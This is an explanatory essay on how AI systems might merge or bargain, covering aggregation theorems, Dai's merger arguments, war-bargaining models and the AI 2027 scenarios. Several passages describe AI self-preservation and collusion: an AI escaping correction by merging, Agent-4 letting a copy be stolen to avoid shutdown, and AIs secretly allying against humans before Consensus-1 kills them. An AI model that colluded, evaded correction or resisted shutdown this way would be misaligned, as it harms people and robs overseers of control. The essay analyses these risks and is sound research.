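Combining the parties' beliefs and values separately, then having the merged agent maximize expected utility with the results, would be simpler, but no reasonable rule for doing this always gives Pareto-optimal decisions. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, that its values depend only on their values, and that the group adopts any belief its members all share. Under these assumptions, the only rules that guarantee Pareto-optimal decisions are dictatorial ones, in which the group takes its beliefs from a single member.

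Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from preferences. If the group's preferences fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, as each member's do, then under some technical conditions only a dictatorship respects unanimous preferences. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, also by Mongin, covers the two-person case. If Red and Blue differ in both their beliefs and their utility functions, and the group prefers whatever both of them prefer, the group must copy one of them completely. If the group must also prefer an option whenever one of them prefers it and the other is indifferent, copying one of them doesn't work either.

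Critch and Russell's agent avoids this result because its ranking of outcomes depends on the facts. It prefers to give the cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if the cake is green, although neither of them cares about color. No single utility function over shares of cake fits both preferences. The agent has a single utility function only in the mixed problem, where each outcome also specifies whose world it occurs in. Dai noticed the same conflict in 2008 and concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into an AI that is rational by the standard definition, yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

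### Probability as caring

Some LessWrong users reply that differences in belief are no obstacle, because we can redescribe them as differences in values. They call this "probability as caring". Someone who is 90% sure that a coin will land heads makes the same choices as someone who thinks the odds are even but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads.

This works for the cake. We can assign both Alice and Bob a 50% belief that the cake is red, then multiply Alice's utilities by 1.8 if it is red and by 0.2 if it is green, and do the opposite for Bob. If the cake is red, giving it all to Alice scores 54 and splitting it scores 36 + 4 = 40, so a robot with equal and fixed weights carries out the bet. If one party assigns zero probability to some possibility, the merged agent can simply serve the other party if that possibility occurs.

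The trick restores Harsanyi's fixed weights but doesn't change what the agent does, so Blue still gets 0.03 of the 100 units. The new description implies that Blue never cared much about a world like this one, although Blue may only have thought such a world unlikely.

Mongin had already studied the formal version, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. With no limits on this dependence, the impossibility disappears, but "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox", because a party's choices no longer reveal what it believes. When Mongin added assumptions that again determine each party's probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned for the states in which the parties' values differed enough.

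### Should a merged agent honor these bets?

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) explains that two people's beliefs and values can both differ in ways that cancel out, so they prefer the same option for incompatible reasons.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Calling it off has a utility of 0 for both. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The first gains 1 by winning and loses 5 by losing, while the second gains 1 by winning and loses nothing by losing. Both want the duel, which is worth 0.1 to the first and 0.85 to the second. But if we average their beliefs and their utilities, the duel is worth −0.75.

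In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group must respect unanimous preferences only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the group averages both its members' beliefs and their utilities, possibly with unequal weights. This result provides a justification for the same method that Dai proposed in 2008.

Dietrich found a flaw in averaging beliefs. Suppose the gentlemen's estimates included some chance that the second gentleman has a better weapon, and they learn that he doesn't. If the group averages their beliefs and then updates, the duel is worth about 0.08. If each gentleman updates first and the group then averages, it is worth −0.19. The group's decision depends on the order of these steps, so the group can't stick to a plan. Dietrich proved that, under mild conditions, the group can avoid this only by averaging values in the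 ordinary way and multiplying beliefs, with each belief raised to a power that reflects its weight and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Under Dietrich's rule, the weights on the parties' values never change, so a party that predicts badly keeps its influence. In the cake example, the combined beliefs give red a 50% chance, and with equal weights on Alice's and Bob's values, the robot splits the cake evenly. Someone designing an AI on behalf of Alice and Bob could choose this rule to protect both sets of values. But two AIs negotiating their own merger would each expect to win the bet, so both would turn down an even split worth 20 for a bet with an expected value of 27.

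## From 2019: the dispute over whether AIs would in fact merge

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai asked what would follow for humans if AIs could merge easily, and concluded that such AIs will have no use for laws among themselves and that an AI humans can correct may be unable to merge. Critics have since questioned whether any AIs could merge, partly because today's leading systems are neural networks with no visible utility function.

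### Law among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson had argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should worry less about the values of future robots than about sharing a law with them. In his comparison, people who have to emigrate look for a country where they can prosper and nobody will rob them, and they care little how its citizens answer surveys about values. Hanson argues that humans and robots can trade while they are about equally capable. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be like retirees, with few skills to offer but property that the law protects. For the law to protect humans in this way, the robots must "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves".

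On this view, robots that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protect robots from one another. Dai answered that AIs with a merged utility function don't need such rules, so they would lose nothing by robbing humans. If so, preserving today's legal institutions would not protect humans.

Separate AIs might also exclude humans from the laws they use among themselves. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the European powers fought one another constantly, yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected protection from the laws Europeans used among themselves would have been disastrously wrong. Hanson's hope therefore requires both that many AIs remain unmerged and that they be unable to exclude humans from the law without damaging it for themselves.

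### AIs that humans can correct

Dai's other conclusion is that merging poses a problem for *corrigible* AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. Suppose Red's owner can correct Red and any successor Red builds, while nobody can correct Blue. If the owner could also correct a joint successor, Blue would be handing its resources to Red's owner. If the owner could not correct it, Red would have escaped correction by merging. Two corrigible AIs with different owners face a similar problem.

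Dai concluded that a safety method has to preserve an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs, because an AI without it may lose to groups that have it. Red's owner could agree to the merger and have their own interests written into the compromise objective, but would then have only one chance to specify them correctly.

The handicap depends on how much better merging is than trading. If AIs can easily make reliable contracts with each other, a corrigible AI loses little by staying out of mergers.

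### Acting as one agent

In 2022, Yudkowsky made the broader forecast that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. In his example, 20 superintelligences with different utility functions share a world with humanity. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with humans, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join agreements that depend on such reasoning.

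*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* gives an everyday analogy. The police question three suspects separately, and two of them know each other well. Each of those two can guess the alibi the other will invent, so their stories match and the third suspect's looks like a lie. They have nothing against him, but they can predict each other and not him.

AIs can behave as one agent without merging. Harsanyi's theorem implies that if 20 AIs with the same beliefs could find and enforce every worthwhile deal, an outsider could not tell their behavior from that of one merged agent. Real deals take effort and resources to negotiate and enforce, so a group falls short of this limit. The dispute is therefore largely about how far intelligence can reduce the effort and resources needed.

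Hanson has said that many things besides values affect coordination, and that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. But Dai thinks most coordination costs come from differences in values, as agency costs do in large companies. Another commenter noted that the kind of values matters too. An AI that wants the universe to contain many paperclips has a reason to help any other paperclip maker, but one that wants to make the paperclips *itself* would compete with them.

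### Is there a utility function to merge?

The most common objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility function. A neural network's goals, if it has any, could be mixed up with its knowledge and skills. One skeptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Dai suggested that the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then build an agent that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Nobody would have to translate the values into a formula. But the two networks may score outcomes on different scales, and Dai accepted that the AIs would probably need to understand the networks, not just run them, to set the weights.

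Superintelligences may be able to work out their own values even if those values are closely entangled with everything else. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that humans could in theory solve the alignment problem, so superintelligences should find it easier and could write down their own values formally. Dai added that a self-improving AI has reasons to do this anyway, since explicit values are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift. Competition would also favor AIs with separable values, because they could merge. AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would have an advantage here, which Dai considers bad news.

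These replies describe what AIs might eventually become, but the first AIs powerful enough to fight over the world might not have reached that stage. Dai also argued that AIs without utility functions could negotiate a compromise and build a successor to carry it out. This avoids extracting a formula, but each side still has to check that the successor will do what they agreed.

### Copies, disguises and free riders

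AIs have some advantages over humans in making agreements. An AI can show others its source code and keep a perfect record of what it has done, and others can run a copy to see how it behaves. But an AI can also copy itself anywhere in the world, which makes it hard to find and punish. Humans have bodies, so they can't hide from a government as easily. AIs may also differ from one another far more than humans do, which would make them harder to predict.

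However, an AI may show whatever code gets the other side to do what it wants, and an AI that always reveals its true code may be easy to exploit. Testing a copy in a sealed environment may also be difficult, because AIs may find it as hard as humans do to contain a mind as clever as their own.

Secure joint construction avoids part of this problem. After the transfer, a leftover copy of Blue poses little threat unless Blue has hidden some chips to run it on.

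Dai argues more generally that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has, and will favor minds that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage. A critic replied that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai meant only cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that it is mutual, such as joint construction. The argument therefore depends on such a mechanism working, and can't be used to show that one will.

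### Would humans see it coming?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, accepts that AIs will get better at coordinating but expects this to happen gradually. Current AIs can't merge. If the ability develops gradually, power should also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the early harms and change course. Barnett expects humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. Flawless coordination would come later, so humans don't have to solve that problem while they are in charge.

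Barnett also disputes Dai's point about law, arguing that agents with different values and unequal power often do better through law and trade than through war, even when one is very strong. He adds that a group of agents that coordinates unusually well doesn't necessarily destroy the legal system.

AIs could gain an ability gradually and still end up merging. A more serious problem for Barnett's forecast is that a gradual change in ability can cause a sudden change in behavior. Duclaux and colleagues saw this in their simulations of toy programs, where cooperation appeared all at once as transparency rose. Dai's proposal has a similar threshold, since two AIs have no reason to hand over their resources until they can fully verify a joint successor, at which point they may hand over everything at once. People might still get a warning from smaller deals between AIs, if the AIs make them openly.

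### Why rational parties fail to agree

Even if AIs could enforce any agreement, they would still have to agree on terms. Dai thinks enforcement is the bigger obstacle in human affairs. For example, universities can easily reward researchers for publishing papers, but they can't easily enforce a deal to reward work on the most important problems. A commenter said bargaining is the obstacle when children fight over a toy, when couples argue about the dishes, and in war.

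War involves both. Suppose country A would defeat country B with 90% probability, at a cost of $1 trillion to each, and both know it. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it to the result, A can attack anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B won't agree to the roll.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the standard model of war as failed bargaining to ask whether humans and AIs would fight. The philosopher's model also helps with two AIs. Suppose A would win with probability $p$, and war would destroy a fraction $d$ of the resources. If A gets a share $x$ in a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war when

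$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

The gap between the two limits is always $d$. If a war would destroy 20% and each side is equally likely to win, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both.

In practice the two sides may disagree about A's chance of winning. If A puts it at $p_A$ and B puts it at $p_B$, there is a deal that both prefer only when

$$p_A - p_B < \frac{d}{1-d}$$

When war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of Red's chance of winning differ by no more than 25 percentage points. In the secret-weapon example, Red put its chance at 80% and Blue put Red's chance at 53%, a difference of 27 points, so they fought. If war would destroy half of everything, a deal is possible unless each side is certain it would win. More destructive weapons therefore make it easier to find a deal, though either side may still lose it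 by bluffing for better terms.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Tests of AI capabilities are weak evidence of who would win, there is no record of past wars between humans and AIs, and humans may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. Two AIs might disagree less, since they are more alike and may analyze evidence in similar ways. But they would also have no record of past wars to learn from, and each would have the usual reason to exaggerate its strength.

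The other main cause of war in Goldstein's account is a shift in power. Suppose 10 units are available today and 990 later. Red and Blue are equally strong now, but Red will have a 90% chance of winning a later war, and any war destroys 20% of what is at stake. If Blue attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 units. If it waits, Red will later insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 990, or about 713 units, which leaves Blue with at most 287, including the 10 available today. So Blue attacks, although an even split that Red could not undo would have given each side 500.

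AIs may be especially prone to this, because more computing power, sudden new abilities or self-improvement could change the balance of power quickly. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can often keep the peace through a continuous shift in power, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies the same two problems in bargains between humans and an AI whose power is growing. The AI may not keep to its earlier terms, and humans may not know how capable it has become.

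An early merger would solve Blue's problem, since Red would no longer exist as a separate agent whose power could grow. The prospect of a power shift is therefore a reason to merge soon, but it also makes the transition dangerous. Goldstein notes that some bargains themselves shift power, as when two countries negotiate over high ground that would give its holder a military advantage. Handing over weapons and chips in stages would also shift power during the merger.

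Better ways to make commitments could also prevent agreement. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, notes that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that two AIs could use this ability to lock in incompatible demands. If Red and Blue each build an agent that will never accept less than 60 of 100 units, no division will satisfy both agents. Secure joint construction limits this risk because both sides must take part, but other ways of proving a commitment might not.

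### The merger in *AI 2027*

The best-known depiction of a merger is in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote seven years after describing the values handshake. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and a weaker Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, have goals that conflict with what humans want. They secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country to build up its military against the other country.

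In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal. A successor called Consensus-1, which both AIs help design, will replace them and promote the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. Under international monitoring, each country swaps the chips running its old AI for chips that run the new one. In fact Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

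This is very close to secure joint construction, with governments supplying the hardware. An appendix explains why neither side would cheat during the swap. A country that broke the deal when 30% of its chips ran Consensus-1 would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once most of the chips are new, Consensus-1 can also search for hidden data centers on both sides.

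The protection is weak at the start and depends on the sides being roughly equal. In the table below, each side's strength is its number of chips, the other side has 100, and both replace their chips at the same rate:

| Share of chips replaced | Cheat has 100 chips | Cheat has 200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 180 against 120 |
| 25% | 75 against 125 | 150 against 150 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 100 against 200 |

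A side with twice as many chips as the other could cheat and still have the advantage until a quarter of its chips had been replaced, so the weaker side would want the stronger one to go first.

Gatlen, in a response to *AI 2027*, doubts that the AIs would get even this far. Agent-5 is much more capable, so DeepCent-2 may be unable to tell whether the design for their successor contains a trick. Checking it properly would take time, during which humans might become suspicious or another company might build a stronger AI. Gatlen also thinks a model's values are fused with the rest of its network and, based only on intuition, puts a 90% chance on Agent-5 needing more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy.

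Gatlen suggests a lottery as an alternative, with one AI deleting itself depending on the result:

| | Open competition | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The lottery doubles each AI's chance of winning and requires no compromise objective. But the loser has to be deleted, and Gatlen sees no obvious way to guarantee this without a stronger third party or a mechanism that one AI could use to delete the other early.

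### A scenario with more rivals

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the setup so that three American companies are within a month of one another. It includes two arrangements between AIs, neither of which is quite the merger Dai had in mind.

An American AI called Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy joins forces with Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI, in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work together throughout the Chinese company. They don't adopt a combined utility function. Each would like to betray the other once it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they keep cooperating.

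Later Agent-4 and Deep-2, the upgraded Deep-1, negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that serves human interests. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, yet they obtain three-quarters of outer space, with 50% going to Deep-2 and 25% to Agent-4. Elara-3 gets Earth and the remaining 25% of space on behalf of the United States and its allies. It accepts because war would kill many people and because it prefers a small certain share to a gamble on everything. In Nash's terms, its rivals exploit its terrible disagreement point.

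Consensus-1 appears in this scenario too, but here the AIs keep their separate goals and it makes sure that each gets its share. To set it up, the AIs need almost a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, and in the meantime the world shuts down about 90% of its AI computing power. Even at the end, the AIs aren't sure they have built the deal into Consensus-1 correctly.

The two scenarios illustrate how a deal could work, but they are not evidence that one would happen. The scenario's author tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and couldn't tell whether the return to Consensus-1, an idea from *AI 2027*, reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination. The author also thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the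 AI Futures Project, found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

### Peace without a merger

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge expects several AIs to hold power for a long time. The leading AI may be able to beat any single rival, but not a coalition. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where players ally against the leader and usually end up in two evenly matched blocs. Dai's 2008 process could also stop at two blocs, and Millidge thinks such a standoff could last indefinitely.

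Millidge suggests that the AIs could escape the standoff by dividing the universe according to their relative power. Millidge believes that defenders have the advantage in interstellar wars, so an AI that had settled a region would be very hard to remove. The AIs might therefore need a referee to enforce the division only until they had spread out. They would miss some gains from trade between regions, but they would not have to trust a successor with everything they own.

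Agents could also write contracts instead of merging. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test in which self-interested agents built on language models bargain over several resources and can write their own contracts. Some economists expect such agents to make detailed agreements far cheaper. Dai's case for merging rested on the high cost of trading, so cheap contracts would weaken it.

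More capable agents may also face harder problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. AIs might solve every dispute that humans have and still get stuck on new ones, over weapons or territory that humans never had.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the AI safety researcher known as plex discussed an arrangement partway between separation and merger. Tang hopes for cooperation like that inside a living cell, where mitochondria, once independent organisms, still do their own work. plex expects competition to favor larger agents that discard such partners. plex allows one exception, modeled on the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, which is run by many separate AIs called Minds. The Minds have something like a values handshake on a few essentials, and they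 would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive.

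## From 2022: objections to the weighted sum and the alternative of a coalition

A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum may leave one party with nothing. Since 2022, some researchers have proposed replacing the sum for this reason. Scott Garrabrant, who studies the foundations of agency, proposed multiplying the parties' utilities instead of adding them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the parties form a *coalitional agent*, in which each keeps its own interests and some power to protect them. Defenders of the sum have good answers when the parties can trust each other completely, so the dispute is now mainly about cases where they can't.

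### Three ways to divide a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob build an agent to divide a cake, and each one's utility is simply their share. Ngo pointed out that a weighted sum then leaves only three possibilities:

- If Alice's weight is above one half, she gets the whole cake.
- If her weight is below one half, Bob gets the whole cake.
- If the weights are equal, every division scores the same and the agent is indifferent.

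Bob would refuse the first agent and Alice the second. The third is fragile because the slightest other consideration would decide how it divides the cake. For example, it would give Alice the whole cake if doing so saved a crumb.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake. But an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a toss to both of its possible results, because it values the toss at the average of the two. A commenter objected that maximizers sometimes like to gamble. For example, an agent whose utility is the square of its money prefers a coin toss for $0 or $2 to a sure $1. Ngo replied that this agent would still rather have $2 than the toss.

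Dai had noticed the problem in 2008. Suppose one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. An even division is useless to both. If a merged agent with equal weights would have a 91% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 90% chance for the staple target, it will always go for paperclips. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. Both AIs would do well with an agent that tossed a coin and then pursued the winner's goal, but an agent that maximizes the sum wouldn't toss the coin, because going straight for paperclips has a slightly higher expected utility.

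One solution is for the AIs to hand their power to a process they both trust, which tosses the coin and then builds an agent with the winner's utility function. The finished agent is an ordinary maximizer. Ngo objects that the loser then has every reason to break the agreement. The objection matters less if both AIs have already transferred their resources and shut down.

### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

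Garrabrant's alternative is to maximize a weighted geometric average:

$$G = u_1^{w_1} \times u_2^{w_2}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' expected utilities, measured from an agreed zero point, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this is Nash's product rule. For the cake, $G$ is highest when Alice's share equals her weight:

| Alice's weight | Division under the sum (Alice/Bob) | Division under the product (Alice/Bob) |
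|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | every division ties | 50/50 |
| 0.51 | 100/0 | 51/49 |
| 0.60 | 100/0 | 60/40 |
| 0.90 | 100/0 | 90/10 |

The product therefore gives "60-40" the meaning most people would expect, at least when each party values resources in proportion to the amount it gets.

The product also favors fair lotteries. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a hat, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either of them makes the product 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so $G$ is 0.5 with equal weights, and the agent prefers the toss. This result depends on the agent averaging each person's utility over the possible results of the toss before multiplying across people. If it multiplied first, it would get 0 whichever way the coin landed.

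Garrabrant uses two Muppets to show how much the scale of a utility function can matter under rules other than maximizing the product. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so an agent that maximizes the sum gives him nearly all of them. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a point, so an agent that maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off would devote nearly everything to him. Multiplying anyone's utility by a positive number doesn't change which choice maximizes the product. The parties still have to agree on weights and on a zero point, but Garrabrant thinks there is more hope of settling these than of finding a common scale.

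### Giving up the independence axiom

An agent that prefers the toss violates the *independence axiom*, one of the standard assumptions behind expected-utility theory. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer "C with probability $p$, otherwise A" to "C with probability $p$, otherwise B", for any gamble C and any $p$ below 1. C is the same in both, so it should not affect the choice.

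Garrabrant rejects this axiom when fairness is at stake. In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the ones below fit the story and assume equal weights. The last column is the product of the two utilities, which ranks the plans in the same order as $G$.

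| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. But if Bob has an 80% chance of getting his dream job, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob has already done well on average and it is Alice's turn. This change in preference violates independence.

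The usual objection is that such a couple can be tricked out of money. They plan on Atlanta, the job falls through, and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay to undo their own plan. Garrabrant answers that they should stick to the plan. He calls this being *updateless*, which means following the policy you would have chosen beforehand, even after you learn how things turned out.

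A commenter proposed an insurance policy as a better deal for both. The couple would move to Boston if the job fell through, and Bob would pay Alice more than enough to make up for it. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximize a sum if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. He had chosen a large, lifelong decision as his example because compensation would be difficult.

The couple's plan also maximizes a weighted sum. In Nash's solution, each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain. With gains of 2.2 and 8.2, the weights are 0.79 for Alice and 0.21 for Bob. An agent that maximized a sum with these fixed weights would score California at 3.7, Atlanta at 2.6 and Boston at 2.4, so it would carry out the same plan. If Alice and Bob could bargain once over everything that might happen, they could maximize the product of their gains to find the weights, then maximize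 the weighted sum from then on, with a tie-breaking rule where needed. The two rules can lead to different choices when the parties face a decision that their bargain did not cover.

### Defending the sum

Another commenter suggested keeping the independence axiom and letting the merged agent's utility function depend on facts, such as whether Bob got the job. For the hat, the merged agent could have this utility function:

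| | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the hat | 1 | 0 |
| Bob gets the hat | 0 | 1 |

This agent gives the hat to whoever won the toss. It satisfies the axiom because it treats "Alice gets the hat after heads" and "Alice gets the hat after tails" as different outcomes. Critch and Russell's agent similarly used the color of a cake to determine whose utility counted.

The method works for any dispute that Alice and Bob foresee, but they have to decide on the toss themselves and write its consequences into the agent's goal. The goal contains no general preference for fairness that the agent could apply to a new dispute.

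Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that there is no need to accommodate a preference for the coin toss. Under Nash's rule, an arbitrator who must give a single item to one of two people has to prefer a coin toss to either direct award, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. Peitler attributes the appeal of the toss to three other considerations. The two people may care about the procedure, so that losing a public toss hurts less than being passed over. A toss is also the obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favorite. Imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret sets the first consideration aside.

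For Peitler, fairness means giving everyone equal consideration, which may still leave one side with everything. The American Arbitration Association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in more than 94.5% of cases. Peitler would replace Nash's rule with relative utilitarianism, the sum of rescaled utilities. He proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of standard axioms plus two about randomizing. Under these two axioms, no lottery over the available options is better than the best of them, and a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either.

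Peitler's argument is persuasive if the arbitrator is assumed to be unbiased, but two AIs negotiating a merger have no such arbitrator. Even a secret toss gives Bob a 50% chance of the hat, so he has good reason to hold out for a toss if the alternative is an agent that will certainly give the hat to Alice.

### A coalition instead of a merged agent

In a March 2025 essay, Ngo raised a more general objection. After Alice and Bob merge, nothing in the new agent protects their interests separately. They may want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities contains only what each of them already wanted. They can't foresee every situation and agree on an outcome for each, and in situations they never considered, the weights might favor the same party every time.

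Ngo proposes that the parties bargain over how to make decisions instead of over outcomes or weights. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each party does best by following it honestly. Ngo's main example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Each gets at least half the cake's value by their own standards, and neither has to believe anything the other says.

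Other simple procedures give each party control over one type of decision, pick a party at random for each decision, or let the parties vote between two options. Ngo compares four things that the parties could agree on:

| Agreement | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A complete plan | Pareto-optimal | Doesn't cover new problems |
| A merged expected-utility maximizer | Satisfies the axioms | Inflexible, and the parties may have no way to build it |
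| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parties can build it | Strategic behavior can undermine it |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable | Hard to design and to reason about |

Even "I cut, you choose" has weaknesses. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. Alice might cut across both flavors, which leaves Bob with half the chocolate, although she would be just as happy if he took all the chocolate and she took all the vanilla. If she knows his tastes, she can do better by cutting off a piece with just over half the chocolate. Bob takes it, and Alice keeps nearly three-quarters of the cake. The procedure guarantees Bob half the cake's value to him, but it may be wasteful, and Alice has a reason to cut honestly only if she doesn't know what Bob likes.

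A veto protects a party more directly. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) derives the utility function of an organization whose two members must both approve a decision. The organization's utility is roughly the lower of the two members' utilities, or their sum if both are negative, whereas earlier marketing research had assumed it was their average. For example, the organization values an option at 15 if it is worth 15 to one member and 25 to the other, and at −5 if it is worth 5 to one and −5 to the other. Each member can block decisions that would hurt it, but the group can miss opportunities that would greatly benefit one member and slightly hurt the other.

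Ngo also sketched a more ambitious design for an agent made up of many smaller agents, or *subagents*. The subagents would combine their beliefs in a prediction market, where traders profit by predicting events correctly. They would choose actions by auction, each bidding for the right to carry out its plan and collect the reward, and would settle disagreements about values by voting.

The proposed voting system is a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose Red and Blue each have half the votes, and each values its own favorite option at 1 and the other's at 0. If both vote for their favorites, each expects 0.5. They can both gain by agreeing to vote for a compromise that each values at 0.7, if there is one. Ngo acknowledges that a subagent may start from an extreme position to win bigger concessions, so this system also rewards threats.

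Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximizers bargaining over decision procedures would often end up with something like this design. As partial support, he cites Critch's work, in which the parties bet their influence on their predictions. He has no proof of the conjecture and describes the whole theory as vague and tentative.

A coalition must also last. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treated a single agent's goals as parties to a bargain. His own childhood goals, for example, still influence what he does, although he is now far more capable. A weak subagent might likewise keep its influence as others become more intelligent, if it secured that influence early. But it is unclear why later, smarter subagents would honor the bargain. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self a reason to break the ones it makes now.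 Drawing on Hanson's writing about how organizations decay, he also warns that an agent may become dysfunctional if every part has a say in every decision. The subagents would therefore need clear boundaries between their responsibilities.

### Which objections survived

Ngo's readers defended the weighted sum, and he conceded several points. One commenter said that Alice and Bob would be more willing to gamble than the cake example implies. If their utility is proportional to the amount of cake, each would trade a guaranteed amount for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. They could therefore build an agent that weights their utilities equally, which would give all the cake to whoever took fewer resources to serve.

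Suppose the agent has 100 units of resources and there are two equally likely situations. In one, a unit makes 1.2 cakes for Alice or 1 for Bob, and in the other, 1 for Alice or 1.2 for Bob. If the agent always divides the units equally, each person expects 55 cakes. If it always gives all the units to the person for whom they make more cake, each expects 60, so the indifference that looked like a defect benefits both. If a unit made less cake for a person the more cake they already had, the agent would give some to both.

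Ngo agreed with all of this and rewrote the passage. His remaining objection was that the arrangement depends on ideal conditions:

- Each party has a reason to lie about how cheap it is to serve.
- A party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to break the agreement.
- Outsiders can manipulate the agent. One of Alice's allies could offer it cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them, and so direct resources that came from Bob toward her.

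Another commenter argued that two AIs should choose a merger on the Pareto frontier. By the geometry behind Harsanyi's theorem, this means building an agent that maximizes some weighted sum of their utility functions. Where the frontier is flat, the AIs can toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become. The commenter expected that realistic AIs, with more complicated preferences than a desire for cake, would face a curved frontier and seldom need the coin.

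Ngo did not dispute the geometry, but replied that the parties may have no acceptable way to reach the frontier. In a marriage where each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But the other spouse would have to trust the dictator to keep considering those wishes, which the dictator would have little reason to do. Democracies likewise tolerate the inefficiency of political competition because people don't trust a single ruler. Ngo concluded that parties who can combine only by relying on one another need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

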